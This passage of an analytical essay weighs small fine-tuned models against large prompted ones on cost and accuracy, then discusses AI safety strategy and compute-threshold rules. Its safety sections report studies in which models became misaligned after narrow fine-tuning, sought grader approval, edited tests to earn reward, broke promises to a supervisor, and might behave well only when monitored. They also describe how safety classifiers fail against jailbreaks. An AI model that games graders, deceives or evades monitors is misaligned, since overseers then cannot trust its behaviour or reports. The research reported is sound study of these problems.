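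Medprompt also needed labelled examples, but it looked them up and put them in the prompt instead of training on them. The furniture shop could do the same with its 5,000 sorted complaints. If a wardrobe arrives late and scratched, the large model's prompt could include five similar complaints that staff sorted as damage, so nobody would have to write out the rule. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues argue for this approach because fine-tuning takes days and commits a team to a fixed design. They combine retrieved examples with a cascade, in which a cheap model answers several times and a more expensive one takes over if the answers disagree.

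In finance, GPT-4 similarly beat a specialised model, BloombergGPT, on several tasks without special training in the field. Bloomberg had trained that 50-billion-parameter model from scratch in 2023 on a mixture of financial and general text. Neither Med-PaLM 2 nor BloombergGPT was small, so both cases concern specialisation more than size.

Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026), in a July *Financial Times* article, say that specialist models reported to match frontier models had often matched only the previous generation. They cite an earlier project in which Harvey and Fireworks AI tuned Kimi 2.6 for legal work. Its results improved by nearly 40 per cent, matching frontier models at an eleventh of the cost. But a new Opus model, which Anthropic had released a few days before the results came out, scored higher than the tuned model on the same tests.

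They expect a tuned model to keep its lead longer if it learns from one firm's private data and judgement rather than a whole profession's knowledge. General models keep learning from public legal and medical material, but they don't have access to a fund manager's internal decisions. Their main evidence is a project by the investment firm Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines. Bridgewater's experts first wrote detailed prompts, but accuracy stalled below 80 per cent. The firm then tuned a model on how its investors actually worked, and accuracy reached 85 per cent at a fourteenth of the cost of frontier models. The tuned model made nearly 30 per cent fewer errors than the frontier models, which implies that the frontier models were wrong about 21 per cent of the time.

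The argument for fine-tuning is strongest where experts can't put their judgement into words. If the advantage came only from private facts, the firm could put those facts into a large model's prompt. *Small but mighty* (2026), by the law firm CMS, describes retrieving a firm's documents as an alternative to tuning that works best on a smaller scale. Bridgewater could also have retrieved its investors' past decisions as examples, as Medprompt did with exam questions, and that might have closed part of the gap. The tuned models' lead is also too recent to show whether it will last. The models in both projects were large, with 235 billion parameters in Bridgewater's and a trillion in Kimi 2.6.

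On everyday sentences, by the strictest criterion, Preply's small model led GPT-5.4 by 18.7 points of F1, but its lead over the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol was less than half that, at 8.7 points. The part of the lead that comes from Preply's own conventions may be harder for the next general model to remove.

Some errors seem to persist in newer models. In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, the data company Toloka reports that, across more than 75,000 graded trials of business tasks, models from rival companies failed the same tasks in the same way, and newer versions repeated the errors. Toloka sells data for training and testing models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. If the conclusion is right, waiting for the next general model won't fix every problem, and a firm's own examples could remain valuable.

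### Breadth

A small model can store fewer facts, which matters when the answer isn't in the prompt. Looking things up doesn't always make up for this. LiteResearcher could search the web and still scored well below GPT-5 on difficult academic questions.

Small models sometimes handle unfamiliar inputs well. The tool selector from Meta and Carnegie Mellon did well with unfamiliar tools, and fell behind Llama 4 Maverick only when requests also required planning in a new subject.

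Small models are also harder to improve by adding a few examples to the prompt. Christou and Tsoumakas cite a 2025 comparison of more than 60 small models, which found that their ability to learn from such examples was still limited. They also cite evidence that small models lose more performance when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, a common way to fit a model onto cheaper hardware.

Tuning can also remove abilities. In *Spectrum Tuning*, instruction tuning often made models worse at adapting to the prompt. That was broad training for general assistants, so the result doesn't show how much a model loses when it is tuned for a narrow task such as sorting complaints. An operator who uses LoRA can also restore the original model by switching off the add-on. The loss matters most when a single request needs both the new skill and an old one, such as sorting a complaint and then answering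 it in Portuguese.

The furniture shop can estimate how much unfamiliar work would cancel its small model's advantage. Suppose the tuned model is right on 93 per cent of familiar complaints but only 60 per cent of those about garden sheds, while the large prompted model gets 88 per cent of both. If a share s of complaints concerns sheds, the two models are equally accurate when

93(1 − s) + 60s = 88, so s = 5/33 ≈ 15%.

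Above that share the large model is more accurate, at least until the shop labels some shed complaints and retrains.

### The break-even point

Training a small model costs money before it saves any. If F is the cost of labelling and training, and cL and cS are the costs per call of the large and small models, the small model breaks even after

n = F / (cL − cS) calls.

Suppose labelling and training cost $20,000, a call to the large model costs $0.004, and a call to the small one costs $0.00025. Fine-tuning then breaks even at n = 20,000 / 0.00375, or about 5.3 million calls. A site that checks 2,000 items a minute would make that many calls in less than two days, while a furniture shop with 200 complaints a day would need 73 years.

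The figure rises quickly as general models get cheaper:

| Large model's cost per call | Break-even number of calls |
|---|---|
| $0.004 | 5.3 million |
| $0.002 | 11.4 million |
| $0.001 | 26.7 million |
| $0.0005 | 80 million |
| $0.00025 or less | Never |

Prices can also fall before the investment has paid off. At the starting prices, a company making 3 million calls a year would break even in about 21 months. But if the large model's price halves every year and the small model's cost stays the same, the yearly savings are $11,250, $5,250, $2,250 and $750, then nothing. That totals $19,500, so the company never recovers its $20,000. If the small model's cost also halved every year, the company would break even during the fourth year.

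A cheaper general model can raise the break-even point for fine-tuning, just as a price cut does. In Fronset's *GPT-6 Luna Ties GPT-6 Sol on Financial Scenario Analysis*, GPT-6 Sol scored 8.8 out of 10 at $0.04 a run and GPT-6 Luna scored 8.63 at $0.0017, a statistical tie. With the same $20,000 outlay and the same small model, fine-tuning breaks even after about 500,000 calls against Sol and 13.8 million against Luna. Two other models at about Luna's price scored only 6.76 and 5.49, so the company would have to test the cheap model on its own work first.

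Putting several inputs into each request can also lower the cost of using the same model. When Mathur and colleagues at Walmart put 20 survey answers into each request to GPT-3.5, the cost of sorting 10,000 answers fell from $16 to $4.80. At that rate, the $11,000 they estimated for the small model would pay for GPT-3.5 to sort about 23 million answers, up from almost 7 million. Larger batches were cheaper still, but at 50 answers per request, 41.5 per cent of the answers got no prediction.

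The basic formula assumes that both models are equally accurate. If each error costs v to put right, and the error rates are eL and eS, the break-even point becomes

n = F / (cL − cS + v(eL − eS)).

If an error costs 50 cents of staff time and the small model makes 5 fewer errors per 100 calls, it saves another 2.5 cents per call, and the break-even point falls from 5.3 million calls to about 700,000. If the small model makes 5 more errors per 100 calls, it never breaks even. A modest difference in accuracy can therefore matter more than the price of the calls. Every retraining also adds to F, so a policy that changes each month can keep delaying the break-even point.

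Multi-step work makes large models much more expensive. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, explains that each step resends the instructions, tool descriptions and conversation so far to the model, and cites data attributing about 85 per cent of a typical session's cost to this input. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a test of how well developers build agents, therefore includes a spending limit. Without one, developers can build a good agent by giving a frontier model the policy and the tools, and their work is mainly writing the prompt. Under the tightest budgets, they have to use cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

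Many teams save money by using a large model only for the hard steps. Tangedipalli and Singh (2026), in *How many of your agent's calls actually need a frontier model?*, tested NVIDIA's software for this and found that 7 per cent of calls needed the best model. Those calls accounted for 68 per cent of the bill. Routing the rest to a cheaper model reduced costs by 74 per cent and accuracy by about six points. Something has to judge which calls are hard, and that costs money too. Routing pays only if the share of calls sent to the cheaper model is more than

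cost of judging a call / (cL − cS).

If judging a request costs $0.001, the large model $0.004 and the small model $0.00025, routing saves money only when more than 27 per cent of requests go to the small model. If the large model's price falls to $0.001, that share would have to exceed 133 per cent, so routing can't save anything.

### When to expect each side to win

A small tuned model is likely to win when:

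- the answer comes from a fixed set or format, and the input contains nearly everything needed to choose it;
- the operator has hundreds or thousands of reliable examples of a judgement that nobody can fully write down;
- new cases closely resemble the training examples;
- the number of calls will pass the break-even point before the rules change or general models become much cheaper;
- the system must answer in a fraction of a second, or the operator needs an adjustable threshold.

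A larger prompted model is likely to win when:

- the task needs wide knowledge, open-ended writing or planning in an unfamiliar subject;
- the operator can state the rules, or can retrieve a few similar examples for each case;
- the rules change faster than the operator can label new examples and retrain;
- a substantial share of cases is unlike anything in the training data;
- there are too few calls to repay the cost of training;
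- the small model leads by only a few points, and a stronger general model is likely to arrive soon.

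## What the pattern implies for AI safety strategy

If a little training can matter more to users than a hundredfold difference in size, safety may depend more on how developers train models than on how large the models are. This would support three strategies: funding alignment training ahead of scale, replacing general agents with narrow systems, and using small tuned models to guard large ones. All three depend on the assumption that a model is safer when a person or grader approves of its behaviour, which isn't always true.

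### The argument that alignment is cheap

Ouyang and colleagues drew a lesson for research strategy from InstructGPT. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions took less than 2 per cent of the computation of its original training.
2. That training made the model more helpful to customers than a hundredfold increase in size did.
3. InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages and about computer code, which were rare in its training data, so people may not have to supervise every kind of task.
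4. Most of the abilities lost in training could be recovered, so developers have little reason to leave a model unaligned.
5. For the time being, then, money spent on aligning existing models does more good than money spent on training larger ones.

The evidence for the second step is mostly about helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues wanted models to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but made little progress on harmlessness. InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were told to answer respectfully, but this advantage disappeared without that instruction. It did not significantly improve on two tests of social bias. Its outputs were more toxic than those of a GPT-3 model of the same size when both were told to give the most biased answer possible. Ouyang and colleagues thought that following such instructions might be their models' greatest limitation,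 and warned that a model that follows instructions better is also easier to misuse.

Alignment and scale can each make the other more valuable, although the fifth step describes them as competing for the same money. In this invented example, an AI company could earn the following amounts a year, in millions of dollars.

| | Without instruction training | With instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| **Small model** | 1 | 4 |
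| **Large model** | 3 | 12 |

As with InstructGPT, the small trained model beats the large untrained one. But training also raises the gain from scaling up, from $2 million to $8 million. If the larger model costs an extra $5 million a year, the company will build that model only if it can train it to follow instructions. OpenAI's results are consistent with this, since people preferred the largest InstructGPT. Cheap alignment training could therefore speed up scaling.

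Companies may not adopt a safety method that makes their products worse, so a defender can argue that commercial appeal is part of the plan. This is a good reason to want safety methods that do little harm to product quality, but customers liking the result doesn't show that a method is good for safety.

### The dispute over RLHF research

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 and co-authored the InstructGPT paper. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he defended that work against critics who believed it had done more harm than good.

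Christiano never expected simple RLHF to be enough, because people can't always judge the consequences of what a model does, and a model might behave well until it is too late to correct it. The case for RLHF was that it was a first step towards more ambitious methods, such as having two models debate in front of a human judge, which also have to learn from slow and expensive human judgements. Researchers can also study how RLHF fails only once someone has built it, and it is hard to interest others in those failures before then.

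The main objection was that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano gave more weight to the free, convenient chat window and to progress in the underlying models that the public had not yet noticed. Christiano also thought that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well, and that others would have developed RLHF before long.

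Christiano and the critic were closer on the numbers than they first appeared. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept that, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the harm was greater, because the $10 billion would go more directly into building such systems and might intensify the race between companies.

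Much of the disagreement depends on how much RLHF adds to supervised fine-tuning. Commenters compared two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained on highly rated outputs and the other with RLHF. Christiano saw a modest difference, but the models may also have had different pretraining data. In a cleaner comparison, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the same model with supervised fine-tuning alone about 73 per cent of the time. That gap is larger than Christiano's remark that imitation works "nearly as well" suggests, though labelers' preferences don't translate directly into sales.

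Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if they would not have, the researchers sped up a dangerous technology. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently has its own effects, and that harmful side effects have to be weighed against the benefits. This is a fair answer, but earlier study of RLHF's failures came with earlier commercial use. The sizes of both effects remain guesses because nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT's release in 2022.

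### Narrow systems in place of a general agent

A second strategy is to avoid building a general agent. The best-known version is Comprehensive AI Services, which Eric Drexler set out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. A service, in this sense, does a bounded task with bounded time and resources. For example, a translation service takes in a text, returns a translation and stops.

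The argument starts from the claim that people want AI for particular jobs, and that even very large jobs can be divided among services. A system built for one bounded task has little use for long-term plans or for power over anything outside the task. Designing new services can also be divided into bounded tasks, so AI could keep improving without anyone creating a single agent with wide-ranging goals. If this holds, a society could have most of the benefits of advanced AI with less risk of losing control of it.

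*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper by NVIDIA researchers, proposed a similar design to reduce costs. It argued that most of the calls an AI agent makes are narrow and repetitive, so small specialised models could handle them and leave only the rest to a large one. Although this argument is about cost rather than safety, it suggests that companies might choose narrow models without being told to. The results for grammar annotation and content screening support the paper's argument, but the results for planning in unfamiliar subjects do not.

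Narrow models can still combine into a general system. Suppose the furniture shop has four models, which sort complaints, decide refunds, write to customers and send the money. None of them can do much alone, but together they run a department. If the first model accepts a false story about a broken wardrobe, the shop can end up paying a fraudster even if the other three work correctly. A small model can also direct a very capable system. NVIDIA's Orchestrator, for example, has 8 billion parameters and directs GPT-5 and other tools.

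The shop can make its system of narrow models safer by capping the refund model's payments at £200 and logging everything that passes between the models. Someone who favours narrow systems can argue that the connections between models are useful places for such checks, but the safety comes from the caps and logs, which the shop could also impose on a single large agent.

A more basic problem is that most small tuned models still have broad abilities. They start from a base model trained on a large part of the web, and fine-tuning changes only a little of it. Walmart's RoBERTa classifier is strictly narrow because it can only return one of 16 topics. A chat model tuned for the same task may usually return one of those topics, but it can also write a poem or a threat unless the surrounding software prevents it.

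### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. For example, it suggested violence when asked for ways to make money quickly. Models trained on secure code did not do this.

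The original test used eight open-ended questions. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports rates of misaligned answers for several models trained on the insecure code.

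| Model | Training method | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI's fine-tuning service | About 50% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's fine-tuning service | About 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | LoRA | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | LoRA | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | All parameters trained | 0.3% |

The first three rows show Betley and colleagues' results as a share of coherent answers. The last two show Drake and Eberstadt's own results as a share of all answers, which makes them slightly lower. The eight questions also make the effect look larger, because the researchers picked them for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, GPT-4o's rate was 6 per cent.

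In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 questions per subject. Every set caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because subtle errors are easier to miss in a training set. Rewarding bad answers through reinforcement learning also caused misalignment, even though the trainers gave the model no examples of the answers they wanted.

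### Whether the effect reaches small models

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) trained 12 open models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. It compared each one with a copy trained on secure code, and repeated the training with a second random seed. Only two models became misaligned with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The smallest models hardly changed, and the effect tended to be more severe in larger models (correlation 0.67).

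Taken alone, this would be a point in favour of small models. But Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size. They fine-tuned eight models of 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on 13 harmful or misleading datasets, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 test items, leaving out any that belonged to the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

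Δ = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceives in 20 per cent of answers before training and 40 per cent after, Δ is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. A Δ of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now behaves badly every time.

| Model | Average of all behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
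| Qwen3, 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.083 |
| Ministral 3, 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3.8, 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 |

The two smallest models changed slightly more than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Some of this change may be general degradation. Gemma 3 4B lost almost six points on tests of general ability, and the share of coherent answers from Qwen3 8B fell by 26.5 points. Each result also comes from a single training run. But copies trained on harmless answers to the same prompts showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause.

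The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Domingues and colleagues also found that training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight original questions, averaged over their models, and that most of their other datasets had a stronger effect. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 of their models became misaligned, including the small ones. Larger models still changed more, with a correlation of 0.90, but that pattern depends partly on models far larger than 70 billion parameters, the largest size Domingues and colleagues tested. Small models therefore seem resistant to a weak trigger such as insecure code but vulnerable to a stronger one such as bad advice.

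The training method matters as well as the model's size. In Drake and Eberstadt's table, training Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code spread misbehaviour with LoRA but not when every parameter was trained. Most organisations would use LoRA, which is cheaper. Training every parameter doesn't always prevent the spread, though, because training on bad medical advice that way still led to misbehaviour in about 22 per cent of answers.

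### Why bad behaviour spreads

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o and found features that became more active after the bad training, including one associated with toxic characters in the original training text. Strengthening that feature made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, the model has learned from fiction and the web what villains are like, and training it to give bad advice leads it to act like one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent.

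Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the whole model takes on an evil character. In models of 14 billion to 32 billion parameters, they measured how close each test question lay to the training examples in the original model's internal representation. The trained models gave worse answers to questions that lay closer, with an average correlation of −0.73. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, such as by turning medical advice into code, cut the effect by about half. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect fragile. A few good examples seemed to reverse it at once, but the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

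The furniture shop's complaint sorter poses little risk, since its training labels are honest and its software accepts only five answers. A model that writes to customers is riskier. If the shop trained it on old letters in which staff talked customers out of refunds they were owed, it might learn to mislead customers about much more than refunds. The damage is often reversible. Wang and colleagues removed the effect of insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. Schreiber and Goldstein avoided the damage by stopping training early, when the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task, but for medical advice this worked only if the models learned much less of the task.

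This evidence weakens the case for narrow models by casting doubt on its assumption that narrow training produces narrow behaviour. It also complicates the argument that models can be aligned with little fine-tuning, because a few thousand examples are enough to undo alignment as well as to create it.

### Small models as safeguards

The third strategy keeps the large general model and puts small tuned models around it. An input classifier checks each request before it reaches the large model, and an output classifier checks each answer before it reaches the user.

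Small fine-tuned models do best on narrow tasks with a fixed set of answers and labelled examples that can be produced in bulk. Deciding whether a text breaks a written rule is such a task. A small model is also cheap and fast enough to check every message, and because it is separate from the model it guards, the two should not always fail together.

Results from content moderation give some support to the first two premises, since Airbnb's small classifier and CoPE matched or beat larger prompted models. But CoPE did much worse on harassment than on hate speech, so how well a guard works may depend on how clearly people can define what it should stop.

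Anthropic has tested the idea on a frontier model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained input and output classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to obtain forbidden information from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent and a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange.

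Small error rates matter because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million messages are harmful and a classifier blocks 95 of them. If it also blocks 0.38 per cent of the harmless messages, or about 3,800, only 2.4 per cent of what it blocks is harmful. If it blocks 0.05 per cent of them, or about 500, the harmful share rises to 16 per cent.

The newer system saves computation by giving every message a light check and sending only suspicious ones to a heavier classifier. If the light check adds 1 per cent to the cost of each message, and 5 per cent of messages go on to a check that adds 24 per cent, the average extra cost is

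1 + 0.05 × 24 = 2.2 per cent.

Part of Anthropic's saving came from very simple classifiers that read the large model's internal activity. That is good for safety but doesn't quite support the case for small tuned models, because these classifiers aren't separate from the model they check. Anthropic also doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so these results don't show what a guard model with under 10 billion parameters can do.

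Two checks catch more harmful messages together when they are separate enough to make different mistakes. If each misses 10 per cent of harmful messages, together they miss 1 per cent when their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10 per cent when they learned from the same examples and miss the same messages.

Detecting some dangers also takes more knowledge than a small guard model has. It may detect that an answer concerns explosives, but it is unlikely to find a deliberate flaw in a long program written by a much stronger model. Classifiers are therefore best suited to detecting forbidden subjects that people can describe, and much less suited to catching a capable model that is misleading its users.

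### When approval and safety come apart

People sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by dropping a correct answer when a user objects. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in five leading assistants. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own views, and both people and reward models sometimes ranked a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. Training a model on such preferences can therefore reward sycophancy.

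OpenAI had this problem with a released product in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users too much. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. In small trials before the release, users had seemed to like the new version. A higher win rate therefore did not protect against the fault, and may have hidden it.

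A model can also learn to pursue the grader's approval for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that pursues what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, stating that OpenAI's grader prefers one thing and its leadership the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI behaved, so the models had no behaviour to copy. If R is how often a copy does a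 certain thing, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader wants it, leadership doesn't) − logit R(leadership wants it, grader doesn't),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to four stages of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. Many of the tests were about harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against the company's leadership, users or European law. When the documents set two of those rivals against each other, the gap between them changed much less across versions, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents about authority.

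In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of training | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the formula above, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late version could be very honest, but only when it believed honesty would score well. Before reading any of the documents, it broke its promise about as often as in the 87 per cent condition.

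Learning to cheat seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research had trained a version of the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss on coding tasks where it could earn the reward by editing the tests. In one of the style comparisons, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Cheating may also have wider effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks later misbehaved on unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues found that cheating on real coding tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment.

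The o3 result comes from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The fine-tuning on artificial documents could also have had unintended effects on the models. None of the models was small by the 10-billion-parameter standard. Still, small agents such as LiteResearcher learn in the same general way, by repeating whatever a grader scores highly, and nobody has shown that they are immune.

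Reward-seeking weakens the cheap-alignment argument most, because a preference test can't distinguish a model that shares its developers' aims from one that has worked out what the judges like. It is also a problem for safeguards. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model in everyday use as a kind of grader, so a large model could behave well because it expects a small model to be monitoring it.

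## What the pattern implies for rules based on training compute

Several governments use the amount of computation that went into training an AI model to decide whether it needs extra scrutiny. If a little post-training can replace a lot of scale, such rules could miss some capable models. The small models that beat larger ones at narrow tasks are only weak evidence of this problem. Large models that improved greatly through reasoning training are better evidence, as are Anthropic's figures on how little computation its recent models took.

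### The case for a compute threshold

A regulator worried about large-scale harm, such as AI that helps attackers break into computer systems, can't test every model. It needs an easy way to choose which ones to examine, preferably before they are trained. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the best measure available for this purpose. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and the company that rents out the processors can confirm it without learning how the model works. A developer who uses less compute to avoid a rule based on it will usually get a weaker model. Such a rule also exempts developers who can't afford a very large training run.

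Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needs. They think most AI rules should not depend on compute.

An NVIDIA A100, a chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 1,000 of these chips would take about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations. Real training would take longer because it never runs at full speed.

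### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is comparably capable. An introductory recital to the Act counts pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data towards the total.

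The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add two tests. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. General-purpose models carry lighter duties, such as documentation. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If they can't find out how much that was, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

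California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, closely follows California's definitions. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A 2023 federal order required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

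| Rule | Threshold | Does fine-tuning compute count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Yes |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Yes |
| EU, modifying someone else's model | One-third of the original's compute | Only the modification counts |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Yes, including reinforcement learning |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Yes, as in California |

The one-third rule will rarely affect an ordinary business. Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, so the threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³. One pass through the furniture shop's 5,000 complaints takes 4.8 × 10¹⁶, about one five-millionth of the threshold. To become a provider, the shop would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens.

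### The objection

The argument against thresholds can be set out in four steps:

1. Post-training takes little computation compared with pretraining.
2. It can improve a model as much as a large increase in pretraining would.
3. A model below the threshold can therefore match models that the threshold was meant to catch.
4. The abilities it gains in this way include the dangerous ones that the rules exist to find.

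### How much computation post-training takes

Fine-tuning of the kind that produced the small models' wins is very cheap. The reinforcement learning stage for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the computation of GPT-3's original training. Preply's grammar model had 0.8 billion parameters and trained on 37,400 conversations of up to 2,500 tokens, so one pass took at most

6 × (0.8 × 10⁹) × 37,400 × 2,500 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

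An A100 at full speed could do the fine-tuning in 24 minutes. The compute used is about 22 million times below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so counting it would not affect whether the model crosses that threshold.

Pretraining can be expensive even for a small model.

| Training | Operations | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Preply's 0.8B model, one pass of tuning | At most 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.000005% |
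| InstructGPT 175B, reinforcement learning | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 0.05% |
| GPT-3 175B, pretraining | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B, pretraining | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |

Llama 3 8B's training compute is well above the EU's 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models, though GPT-3, with 22 times as many parameters, used only about three times the threshold. But an 8-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 208 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵, nearly 14 times as many as Meta used. Even the far larger DeepSeek-V3 is below 10²⁵, because it used only a fraction of its parameters for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens.

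The claim that post-training takes little compute is less true of reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Shortly before OpenAI released the first of these in late 2024, Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. They therefore recommended counting only pretraining compute. They also pointed out that scaling laws describe only pretraining, and that many companies may fine-tune the same model, so its total would need constant recalculation.

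A 2025 essay by the research group Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind gives larger figures. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3's base model into the reasoning model R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Leading developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, a stage that starts at 10 per cent of pretraining would use more compute than pretraining within about six months. Such growth can't continue for long, because developers would run out of chips, but it undermines the argument for leaving post-training out of the count.

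R1-Zero also shows that a model can improve greatly while staying below the EU's compute thresholds. Its reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, or about 6.6 × 10²³ operations. That brings the total to about 4 × 10²⁴, well below 10²⁵. If another company had done the same training on DeepSeek's base model, it would not have become the new model's provider, because it would have used less than a third of the original compute. Yet R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 10 to 71 per cent during this training.

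### How much pretraining a gain is worth

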